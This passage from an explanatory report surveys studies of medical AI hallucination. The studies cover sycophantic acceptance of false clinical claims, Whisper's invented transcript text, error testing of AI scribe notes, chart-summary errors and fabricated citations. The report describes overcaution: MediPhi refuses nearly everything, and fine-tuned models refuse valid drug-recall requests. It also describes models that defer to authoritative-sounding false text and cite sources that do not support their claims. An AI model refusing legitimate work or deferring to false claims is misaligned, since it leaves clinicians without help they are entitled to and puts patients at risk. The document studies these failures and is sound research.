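The Mount Sinai group's next study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used false medical advice instead of invented terms. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives lower figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.

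The false claims came in three kinds of text:

- real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation
- health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short scenarios that physicians had written and checked

One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance instead of flagging it as unsafe.

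A good summary would report this advice and flag it as a dangerous error. Repeating it without comment would be faithful to the note but would pass the error on to the next reader.

Overall, the models accepted the false claims in roughly 32% of cases, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. With neutral wording, they accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. The researchers attribute the gap to the notes' confident clinical style, but the claims themselves also differed. Popular myths such as those from Reddit have often been debunked online, so the models may have been trained on the corrections, whereas doctors made up the false discharge advice for the study.

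The researchers got better evidence by repeating the same claims with ten kinds of fallacious argument attached. Adding that many people supported a claim made models almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it, perhaps because such phrases often accompany bad advice in the training text. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a senior clinician or warned that ignoring it would have serious consequences.

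GPT-4o did best, accepting only 10.6% of the false claims, although it had failed on 53% of the scenarios with an invented detail. The tasks were different, as the researchers here scored whether models accepted a claim and whether they recognised the faulty argument. Asking a model to assess a text may itself work as a warning, while a question about a patient draws attention away from the one odd term.

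Some of the models with extra medical training did much worse than GPT-4o, which fits the earlier comparison of general and medical models. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

### Requests that contradict known facts

In the invented-term test, a model may fail because nothing in its weights shows that the term is fake. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, ruled out this explanation in *When helpfulness backfires*. They used pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, which their earlier work had shown the models could match almost perfectly.

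They then asked each model to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and people should take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense, because the two have the same active ingredient. They tried this with 50 drugs, from very common to rare, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time.

The researchers next changed the instructions. One addition told the model that it could refuse, and another told it to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. Permission alone raised refusals to 62% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4. The two additions together worked better:

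| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama3-70B | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |

Llama3-8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, wrote 94% of the letters when given the plain request. With both additions, it refused 66% of the requests without giving the correct reason. In those cases, it apparently responded to the signal that refusing was acceptable without identifying what was wrong with the letter.

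The reminder about drug names is also limited, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model will need. A product could remind its model about brand names in every conversation, but it could not list every other fact that a user might get wrong.

Fine-tuning offers a way around this. The researchers collected 300 good refusals that larger models had written with both additions in place. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B to give those refusals in response to the plain request, which in effect moved the instruction into the weights. They estimate that the computing for Llama3-8B cost less than $10.

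After training, the models received 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. The prompts did not tell them they could refuse. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and the share with the correct reason rose from 5% to 79%. Llama3-8B's refusals rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70% of cases, up from none. The improvement carried over to subjects outside medicine, including writers and their pseudonyms, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drug names.

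The researchers found negligible losses in general ability on ten benchmarks, including the US medical licensing exams. But these benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor test of whether a model has become too ready to refuse.

To test whether the fine-tuned models would also refuse valid requests, the researchers wrote 20 reasonable ones, half of them based on real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The paper says that fine-tuning "did not lead to over-rejection", which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o-mini refusing a quarter of the valid requests and Llama3-8B refusing two-fifths. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but both models refused more often than before the training. The reason given in the refusals was that the request might be unrealistic, which would be little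 help to a pharmacist trying to send out a genuine recall notice.

### Deference or missing knowledge

Chen and colleagues call their result sycophancy, meaning that a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief despite having the knowledge to reject it. That definition fits the drug-name letters well but the invented diseases less well. No textbook states that the Dellmore sign does not exist, so a model can reject it only by distinguishing a term absent from its training data from one that is merely rare.

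Asking the model in a fresh conversation whether the Dellmore sign is real could separate the two causes. If it answers no, but explains the sign when it appears in a patient's notes, the failure is deference. If it describes the sign in both cases, the user's wording is not the main problem. GPT-5's failures fell steeply after one prompt, which suggests that deference, or at least a tendency not to question the input, caused most of them. The prompt helped the six earlier models less, so missing knowledge may have caused a larger share of their failures.

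In a larger test, *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) first recorded which of 10,932 medical questions each model answered correctly. They then added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Across 11 configurations of recent models, 51.5% of the correct answers became incorrect, and most of these switched to the answer the false sentence supported.

A few of the switches may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of cases. In the rest, the added sentence may have changed the problem, but that share is too small to explain a 51.5% failure rate.

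Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of these questions to compare two kinds of false sentence. One gave fabricated medical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The bare assertion misled the models more often, which suggests that faulty medical reasoning is not the main problem. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the evidence, and two open models showed the same pattern.

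This looks like deference, mainly to text that sounds official and not necessarily to the user. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often when Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed the bare assertion to an authority, 53 points more often when they gave no attribution, and only 4 points more often when they attributed it to a patient. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference across their models, with false claims overturning 69.5% of correct answers when they seemed to come from a guideline or hospital document and 18.5% when they came from a patient. In a hospital, official-sounding text includes old notes in which a mistaken diagnosis has been copied from one entry to the next.

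The influence is also hard for a clinician to see. In a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention the bare assertion. Some of those answers did not follow it, but 61% gave the wrong option.

A false statement counts as a hallucination here whether it came from deference or ignorance, and the cause makes no difference to the patient. It matters to the developer because the remedies differ. A model that defers to the question needs training on questions with false premises, where it is rewarded for correcting them. The 300 refusals provided this training, and reinforcement learning against false claims could too, if the training questions include such premises. If the model lacks the knowledge, the same training may only teach it to refuse anything that looks unusual. It then needs retrieval, or training in when to say that it does not recognise a term.

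Zhou and colleagues' experiment with web search supports the case for retrieval, though only for a strong model. On a set of especially difficult questions, a false sentence overturned 81.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its correct answers with search. Finding the right source does not help much if the model cannot reliably distinguish correct information in the source from the false claim.

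More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. With it, the share of correct answers lost fell slightly for GPT-5.4, from 39.6% to 36.1%, but rose from 37.5% to 54.0% for Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions improved. A model that reasons at length from a false rule can reach the wrong answer more reliably.

### Warnings on newer models

A one-line warning cut GPT-5's error rate from 65% to 7.67%, but warnings helped less in later tests. Zhou and colleagues warned three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that added medical context could be false, outdated or misleading. The warning reduced the share of correct answers overturned by the false sentence by only 10 to 14 percentage points. This test was harder in one respect, because the models had to reject a plausible claim about real medicine, whereas GPT-5 had only to doubt a term that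 does not exist.

A related Mount Sinai-led study tested whether models would follow unsafe clinical instructions. Short safety reminders lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 open models (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so a hospital has good reason to try one, but it should measure the effect on its own model, including on legitimate requests.

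The newest models Zhou and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 from March and Gemma 4 from April. Their failure rates may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or other models released since. GPT-5 had a higher default failure rate than GPT-4o, which is a reason to repeat the test on each new model rather than assume an improvement. Each question needs more than one run, because in the study of unsafe instructions, about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs gave inconsistent results, and some switched between safe and harmful choices.

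## Redesigning a note-writing tool: Whisper and the Tortus experiments

The Mount Sinai researchers planted false details by hand, but an AI scribe can introduce them itself. Its language model works from a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, which can make mistakes. If the transcript contains a drug nobody mentioned, a note that lists the drug matches the transcript but misreports the consultation. The language model can also add errors when it writes the note. Developers have worked on both stages, mostly by retraining the speech recognition and rewriting the language model's instructions for the note.

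### Invented passages in Whisper's transcripts

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. Its encoder converts sound into numbers, and its decoder, which is a language model, writes the transcript token by token from those numbers and the words it has already written. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) attributes Whisper's hallucinations to this design. When a recording contains little or no speech, the decoder falls back on text that is likely in general. It has no token for silence, so it can only leave a pause blank by ending the transcript.

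In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large outside test of Whisper. They used 13,140 short clips from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Invented text usually changes from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed every clip twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for clips where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

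One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The rest of the text in such transcripts was often highly accurate, which makes the invented text harder to notice. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because they contained invented violence, family relationships or health problems.

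Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were the cause, since 41% of the average aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. Their statistical analysis supports this, but the effect is modest and only part of the explanation. Raising the silent share of a clip from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words increase them by about 75%. Consultations contain both long stretches of talk and pauses while the doctor types or examines the patient.

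The researchers also ran the 187 clips through speech-recognition tools from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, so they could not have found clips on which only another tool would fail.

Later work contradicts their conclusion. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Annotators marked words that had no phonetic connection to the audio. All seven models invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips, and the Nvidia models fell in the middle of that range. The researchers picked the clips on which the models disagreed most, so these are not everyday rates. The usual measure of transcription quality, the share of wrong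 words, often failed to reveal the inventions. Some occurred in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25%.

When Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper again in December 2023, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Chance cannot explain such a large drop, since Whisper had invented text for 125 of the clips in both earlier runs. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. A developer can therefore remove most of a known set of hallucinations within months.

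### Nabla's medical version

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that hospitals were using Whisper despite OpenAI's advice against using it in "high-risk domains". Schellmann had also worked on the aphasia study. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed 7 million visits. In one of the researchers' examples, which did not come from Nabla, Whisper invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

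Nabla's tool erased the original audio, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said. The company replied that storing every recording would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. It let clinicians opt in to storing audio from individual visits if the patient consented and the clinician's employer allowed it.

Raison and Humeau explain in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that Nabla retrained Whisper on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. The software also splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to look for proof of each one in the transcript and the patient's existing information. This can catch errors made in writing the note, but it is much weaker against speech recognition errors, because an invented sentence in the transcript looks like proof. For those errors, Nabla relies mainly on the retrained Whisper and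 on the clinician, who reviews the note soon after the visit.

Nabla then ran its model on the 187 clips. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau report that reviewers compared the transcripts with the correct text in three rounds and found no hallucinations. They call the model "immune to the specific issues observed in Whisper". The result is encouraging, because Nabla's model is derived from Whisper and might have inherited its failures on these clips. But the five rival companies' tools had also produced no hallucinations on them, and Whisper itself was down to 12. The test also did not cover clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly, where retraining could have introduced new errors. A random sample of medical recordings would have been a better test.

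### Teaching speech recognition to stay silent

Many hallucinations are stock phrases such as "thank you". In the earnings calls, each model's ten most common hallucinations made up 55% of its total on average, and the top 30 made up 75%. Software can delete such phrases from a finished transcript, and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested this with a list of common hallucinations. But this method could also delete a "thank you" or "yes" that a patient really said, and it won't catch an invented drug.

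In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself. They disabled the attention heads in Whisper's decoder, the components that control which earlier words influence the next one. Testing the heads one at a time, they found that 3 of 20 accounted for more than 75% of the inventions on recordings of city sounds. Fine-tuning only those three on audio without speech cut inventions by over 80%, while the word error rate on clear English speech rose by less than 0.1%.

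Tests on clear English speech may not reveal everything the model has lost, however. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had fine-tuned on a mixture that included non-speech audio. It produced words for only 7 of 42 empty-room recordings, compared with 26 for the standard large-v3 model. But it also recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that were in the audio, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking.

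Zolkepli trained the model on both situations. He collected 40,891 phrases that speech models tend to invent, in 100 languages, and used text-to-speech software to record many of them. The model had to write nothing when the audio contained no speech, but "thank you for watching" when a voice said it. He also trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented text on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

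The best model improved on both measures, writing words for one of the 42 empty-room recordings and recovering 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Real recordings without speech are harder, and it still wrote words for those 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

*Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that OpenAI's December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. It does not give the underlying rates. OpenAI now recommends a later model, GPT-Transcribe, and will shut down its hosted version of Whisper in February 2027. Anyone can still run the open version, which users download about 4.6 million times a month.

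GPT-Transcribe also creates a new way for false details to enter a note. Developers can give it keywords they expect to hear, such as drug names. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells them to check for "keyword hallucination", in which a suggested word appears in the transcript although nobody said it. A scribe might supply the patient's medication list to improve the spelling of drug names. If the model then inserted one of those drugs, the clinician could easily miss the error because the patient had taken that drug at some point.

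### How Tortus classified errors in notes

The scribe company Tortus published a long series of note-writing experiments. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from written transcripts of mock general-practice consultations, so errors in speech recognition did not affect the results. Doctors then compared each note with its transcript.

Two doctors reviewed each note, marking every sentence that the transcript did not support and every relevant sentence of the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors received £5 per note to compare an average of 29 sentences with a transcript of 110, so some may have worked quickly and missed errors.

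Asgari and colleagues divided the 191 hallucinations into four types:

- Fabrication (82): the note contains something the transcript does not, such as a follow-up appointment that nobody arranged.
- Negation (56): the note denies a relevant fact, for instance by recording "no chest pain" for a patient who reported it.
- Contextual error (33): the note mixes up unrelated topics, such as advice about a rash and a discussion of knee pain.
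- Causality (20): the note gives a cause that nobody stated, perhaps blaming headaches on stress at work.

An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By this standard, 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%). A hallucination was therefore more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

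Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists treatments, tests and follow-up. Asgari and colleagues reported figures of 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms. These appear to be percentages of all 191 hallucinations, which would mean that 40 of the 84 major ones were in the plan. Most negations also appeared there. Errors in the plan are especially bad because other staff may act on it without having heard the consultation.

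Tortus then scored the risk of each kind of major error, using a method from medical-device safety that combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do. Harm is rated from brief inconvenience to the death of several patients, and a rare error that could kill someone can therefore receive a higher risk score than a frequent one that only causes inconvenience.

### Which changes helped

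Tortus measured the errors from one configuration, changed the instructions or the sequence of steps, and measured again. It ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each. The most informative results are these:

| Configuration | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions (experiment 3) | 9, of which 4 major | 24 | 114 |
| Facts extracted first (experiment 5) | 54, of which 25 major | 47 | 188 |
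| Revised instructions (experiment 8) | 1 major, plus minor ones | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed data fields, early version (experiment 6) | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data fields, final version (experiment 11) | 3, of which 2 major | 0 | 54 |

The instructions given to GPT-4 in experiment 3 included the warning that "every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 dropped this warning and used a more detailed template and more specific style rules. The model had to include important negative findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities mentioned. It could also mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown", which is a form of abstention.

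Tortus aimed to change only one thing at a time, but these two sets of instructions differed in several ways, so we can't tell which change helped. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be luck. If both sets of instructions were equally good, five errors would still split four to one, or more unevenly, over a third of the time. Tortus's summary for NHS managers reports this as a "75% reduction in major hallucinations" without giving the counts. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing.

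Compared with Tortus's original instructions, Experiment 8 reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor.

Between experiments 6 and 11, the company improved a version that writes the note into fixed fields for an electronic health record. It added similar style rules and restricted the headings the model could use. Major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations barely changed. In both series, better instructions most clearly reduced omissions.

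The worst configuration was experiment 5, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 in experiment 3, and more omissions, possibly because short facts lose their context. "Chest pain" on a list could be the patient's symptom, her father's, or something the doctor asked about and she denied. The model then has to guess which, and it can't use anything missing from the list when it writes the note. Nabla also splits text into facts, but only to check a note that already exists, so a bad split cannot remove anything from the transcript.

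A new template in experiment 16 also backfired, producing more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than experiment 8. Even a change that looks harmless can make a scribe less safe, so a company needs to measure errors again after every change.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful design can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. They cite an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. The AI notes in Experiment 11 had 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, although the two studies used different reviewers and definitions. Experiment 17 is a closer comparison, because members of Tortus's clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts and reviewers judged them by the same rules as the AI notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

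These results come from one model, GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Tortus also chose its best instructions using the same consultations it used to test them. Instructions can fit a small set of examples too closely, so the company should have confirmed the low rates on consultations it had not used in the design.

### From sentences to notes

The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% is an average across all 18 experiments, so it does not describe any particular product. The average includes the experiment that extracted facts first, the notes that clinicians wrote, and a test that started from a deliberately bad note. It is also a rate per sentence, whereas clinicians sign whole notes.

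If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, and hallucinations occur independently of one another, the probability that a 30-sentence note contains none is 0.9853³⁰, or about 0.64. About 36% of such notes would therefore contain at least one.

Hallucinations cluster in the same notes because one mistake often leads to others. If the model writes down the wrong diagnosis, it may repeat the error in the assessment, the problem list and the plan, putting three false sentences in one note. Some consultations are also more confusing, and some configurations produce more hallucinations. The share of affected notes equals the average number of hallucinations per note divided by the average number per affected note. Tortus found 0.42 per note, so if affected notes averaged two each, only 21% of notes would be affected.

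The experiments show some of this clustering. Experiment 5 produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 of the 450 notes. If all 191 were spread at random, 35% of the notes would contain at least one. Accounting for the concentration in Experiment 5 lowers that to about 31%. Clustering within individual notes would lower it further, but only a direct count of affected notes, like the one Fox and colleagues made for commercial scribes, could establish by how much.

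The three hallucinations in experiment 11 affected at most three of the 25 notes, or 12%. But with so few notes, the true share could be as high as about 31%.

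## Answering from the record or the literature: a hospital chart tool and cited answers

Tortus could give GPT-4 the full transcript of each consultation because the transcripts were short. A hospital patient's record can hold hundreds of notes, and the medical literature is far larger. Tools that work from such collections rely on retrieval, in which software searches for relevant passages and gives only those to the model. Many of these tools also attach citations so that the reader can check a statement against its source.

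### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, did this with reports of clinical trials to check what AI models had written about them. Each passage was 1,400 characters long, or roughly 200 words. Neighbouring passages shared 200 characters, so that a short sentence at the boundary would appear whole in at least one of them.

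The software then ranks the passages by how well they match the question. Liang and colleagues used BM25, a long-established keyword search method that gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, and more for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage needs more matches than a short one to reach the same score.

The main alternative is semantic search, in which a second model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can match "blood sugar tablets" with "metformin" even though they share no words. It can also confuse texts that are mostly alike, such as notes about two drugs of the same type.

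Next, the system puts the highest-ranked passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The passages make the model more likely to produce statements that agree with them, but it can still produce statements that don't.

The last step is to add citations. The model can write a passage's number after each statement, or software can look for a matching passage once the answer is complete. Either way, software can copy the author, title and date from the original document, so the model cannot invent them. The model can still cite a real source for a statement that the source does not support.

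### Where the answer can go wrong

Suppose a doctor asks why a patient's metformin dose went up. On 3 March, a colleague started the patient on 500 mg because of a high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months. On 24 March, the colleague doubled the dose after noting that the patient tolerated the drug, and planned another HbA1c test for June. The right answer is that the patient tolerated the starting dose.

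The search may miss the note of 24 March, for example because the colleague abbreviated the drug's name. The model would then have the old and new doses from the medication list but no reason for the change. It should answer that it found no reason, but it could easily generate a plausible one.

Even with the right note in the prompt, the model may misread it, perhaps by treating the June test as already done.

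The model may also read the notes correctly but draw a conclusion they don't support. For example, if the HbA1c was high and the dose went up three weeks later, the model might answer that the colleague raised the dose because the diabetes was getting worse. It could cite a real note for each fact, but neither note would show why the colleague raised the dose.

An AI summary made almost the same mistake in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated general-practice records. It attributed a higher metformin dose to "worsening control", but a clinician who read the full record found that the patient had tolerated 500 mg and that nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c test.

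Citations help with some of these errors more than others. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's essay, distinguishes three checks: that a source exists and contains the claim, that the model interpreted it properly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. A link makes the first check quick. For the last, the reader may have to work through the evidence again, which removes much of the reason for using the tool. Links also can't reveal a relevant note that the search missed.

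### The chart tool at Mount Sinai

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, has built generative AI into its software. McGunigal (2025), a presentation of Epic's products in *Healthcare Intelligence*, lists IP Insights among the features already in use. Mayo Clinic is studying what appears to be the same product in *Qualitative Assessment Of Generative AI Inpatient Insights*. By June 2026, clinicians were calling up Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), an Idem Labs paper that argues for outside evaluation of such tools.

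Bodanki and colleagues evaluated 706 IP Insights summaries from 445 patient encounters across Mount Sinai's seven-hospital system. Three of the researchers had also worked on the first planted-detail experiment. Their preprint appeared on medRxiv in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises its results.

The researchers built an AI detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", or single facts, and checks them for hallucinations. For instance, "metformin increased to 1,000 mg on 24 March because of worsening control" contains a dose, a date and a reason, and the reason could be wrong even if the dose and date are right. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five others, and then ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units.

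The headline's "twelve percent of time" is therefore misleading, because the figure is a share of facts, not summaries. The average summary contained about 60 facts, and the detector flagged seven of them. Tortus's doctors found only 0.42 hallucinations per note, though the notes were shorter and the doctors judged whole sentences by hand.

Yesil Science also calls the flagged facts "fabricated", which is too strong. This kind of detector can flag an over-interpretation or a wrong date as well as an invention, and it can flag a true statement if it misses the supporting note.

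The detector agreed with the physicians on 286 of the 295 units in the five test summaries, or 96.95%. But hallucinations are a minority of units, so high agreement is easy to reach. If they made up 12% of units, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the physicians 88% of the time. The nine disagreements also make the true hallucination rate uncertain. Assuming the five summaries were typical, it would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms and nearer 15% if all were missed hallucinations. Even 9% would mean about five hallucinations per summary. The rate doesn't show how many could have harmed a patient.

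IP Insights used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. A good summary may need only a few notes, since hospital staff copy text from one day to the next and much of it repeats. Using so few is still risky, because the summary for a patient with 200 notes would draw on about 12, and if the only mention of a drug reaction were in one of the other 188, the model could not include it. Finding out how often this happened would require counting omissions.

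The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The others may have differed only in which true facts they included, but two doctors caring for the same patient could still start from different accounts.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient and 46.1% used it frequently. Yesil Science also reports that 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification, and presents this as a sign of scepticism. Given seven flagged facts per summary, it is more worrying that so many were comfortable checking so little.

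Other hospitals have had mixed results with similar tools. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians gave positive feedback on 133 of 208 summaries and negative feedback on the rest. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, doctors in training edited AI-drafted accounts of hospital stays less than physician-written ones, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

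According to TechTarget, Stanford tried a different design. Its software drafts a summary from the admission history and the latest note, then revises it by going through the notes in chronological order, with cross-checks and citations. This design depends less on a search finding the right note, but the model can still misread what it receives.

### Invented references

Early chatbots often cited nonexistent papers in their medical answers. A reference has a regular form, with surnames, a year, a journal and a title full of predictable words, so a language model can produce a convincing one even when no such paper exists.

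Aljamaan and Malki (2024) gave six chatbots the same ten medical prompts and asked for ten references per prompt. Google's Bard provided none. Of the 500 references from the other five, 169 had a false title and 308 did not fit the subject of the prompt. The researchers combined six bibliographic details and relevance into a score, where a higher score meant more hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and Elicit and SciSpace, two tools for searching research papers, scored 1. Bing's chatbot could search the web, so access to a search engine was not enough to prevent hallucinated references.

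A later model had the same problem. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 203 orthopaedic exam questions and got 78.3% right. The researchers checked the references in 88 of the answers and found fabricated or misrepresented ones in 29, or 33%. But this sample included all 44 wrong answers and only 44 of the 159 right ones. Half of the wrong answers had bad references, compared with 16% of the right ones. If the right answers in the sample were typical, the rate across the whole exam would be about 23%.

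Tools that retrieve papers from a database have largely solved the problem of fabricated citations. The best known is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with cited research and receives more than a million questions a day from US physicians. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. A systematic review of 11 studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but its accuracy varied in complex cases.

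A database can prevent invented references because the details come from outside the model. Similarly, one of the theorems that rule out hallucination-free models does not cover a model that can consult an outside source of truth. But a real reference may still not support the claim beside it, and Lotan and colleagues did not test for this. Answers averaged 33 citations each, so few doctors would have time to check them all.

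Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier test in which 30% of GPT-4's individual medical statements were not supported by the references it cited, even with retrieval.

### Right verdicts without support

Liang and colleagues tested whether three OpenAI models, GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, could support their own assessments of clinical trials. The models judged the risk of bias in 97 randomised trials of mental-health programmes. For each trial, they answered standard questions, such as whether missing data could have distorted the result, and explained their answers. Expert reviewers had already assessed the same trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews.

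Each prompt contained text and tables from the trial report, and the models did not use retrieval. Liang and colleagues used it only afterwards, to find the five passages that best matched each answer and its explanation. GPT-5 then judged whether those passages supported the answer, contradicted it or contained no evidence for it.

On average, the passages supported only 60–65% of the answers. The models usually agreed with the human reviewers about whether there was a problem, but not about how serious it was. In the overall verdict for each trial, GPT-5 always agreed with the reviewers about whether there was a problem, but about 37% of its verdicts lacked support. As in *MedAgent-R1*, a correct answer could come with a justification that wasn't in the evidence.

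Ashoo cites these figures as a sign of how much checking doctors would have to do, but the figures probably overstate how much the models invented. The five passages came to at most 7,000 characters, a small part of a typical trial report, and supporting evidence may have been elsewhere in the report. The share of supported answers rose each time the researchers increased the number of passages, from one to three to five, so it might have risen further with ten. Some correct answers are also about what a report leaves out, such as how the trial staff concealed the group assignments, and no passage will state the omission.

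The differences between the models were small. Even GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than GPT-5, came within a few percentage points of it. This also suggests that the task and the checker determined much of the result. But the model still mattered somewhat. When Liang and colleagues reduced GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum, the supported share fell from 65.5% to 55.9%.

The experiment is still relevant to retrieval, because it removes most of the difficulty of finding the right document. Each model started with the correct trial report, but some of its answers contradicted the report or went beyond it, and a better search engine would not have corrected those answers.

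### OpenEvidence against general models

The largest comparison of clinical search tools with general models favours OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each question, specialists in the field compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them, and chose the better one or called them about equal. In all, 149 physicians took part.

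The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

| System | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
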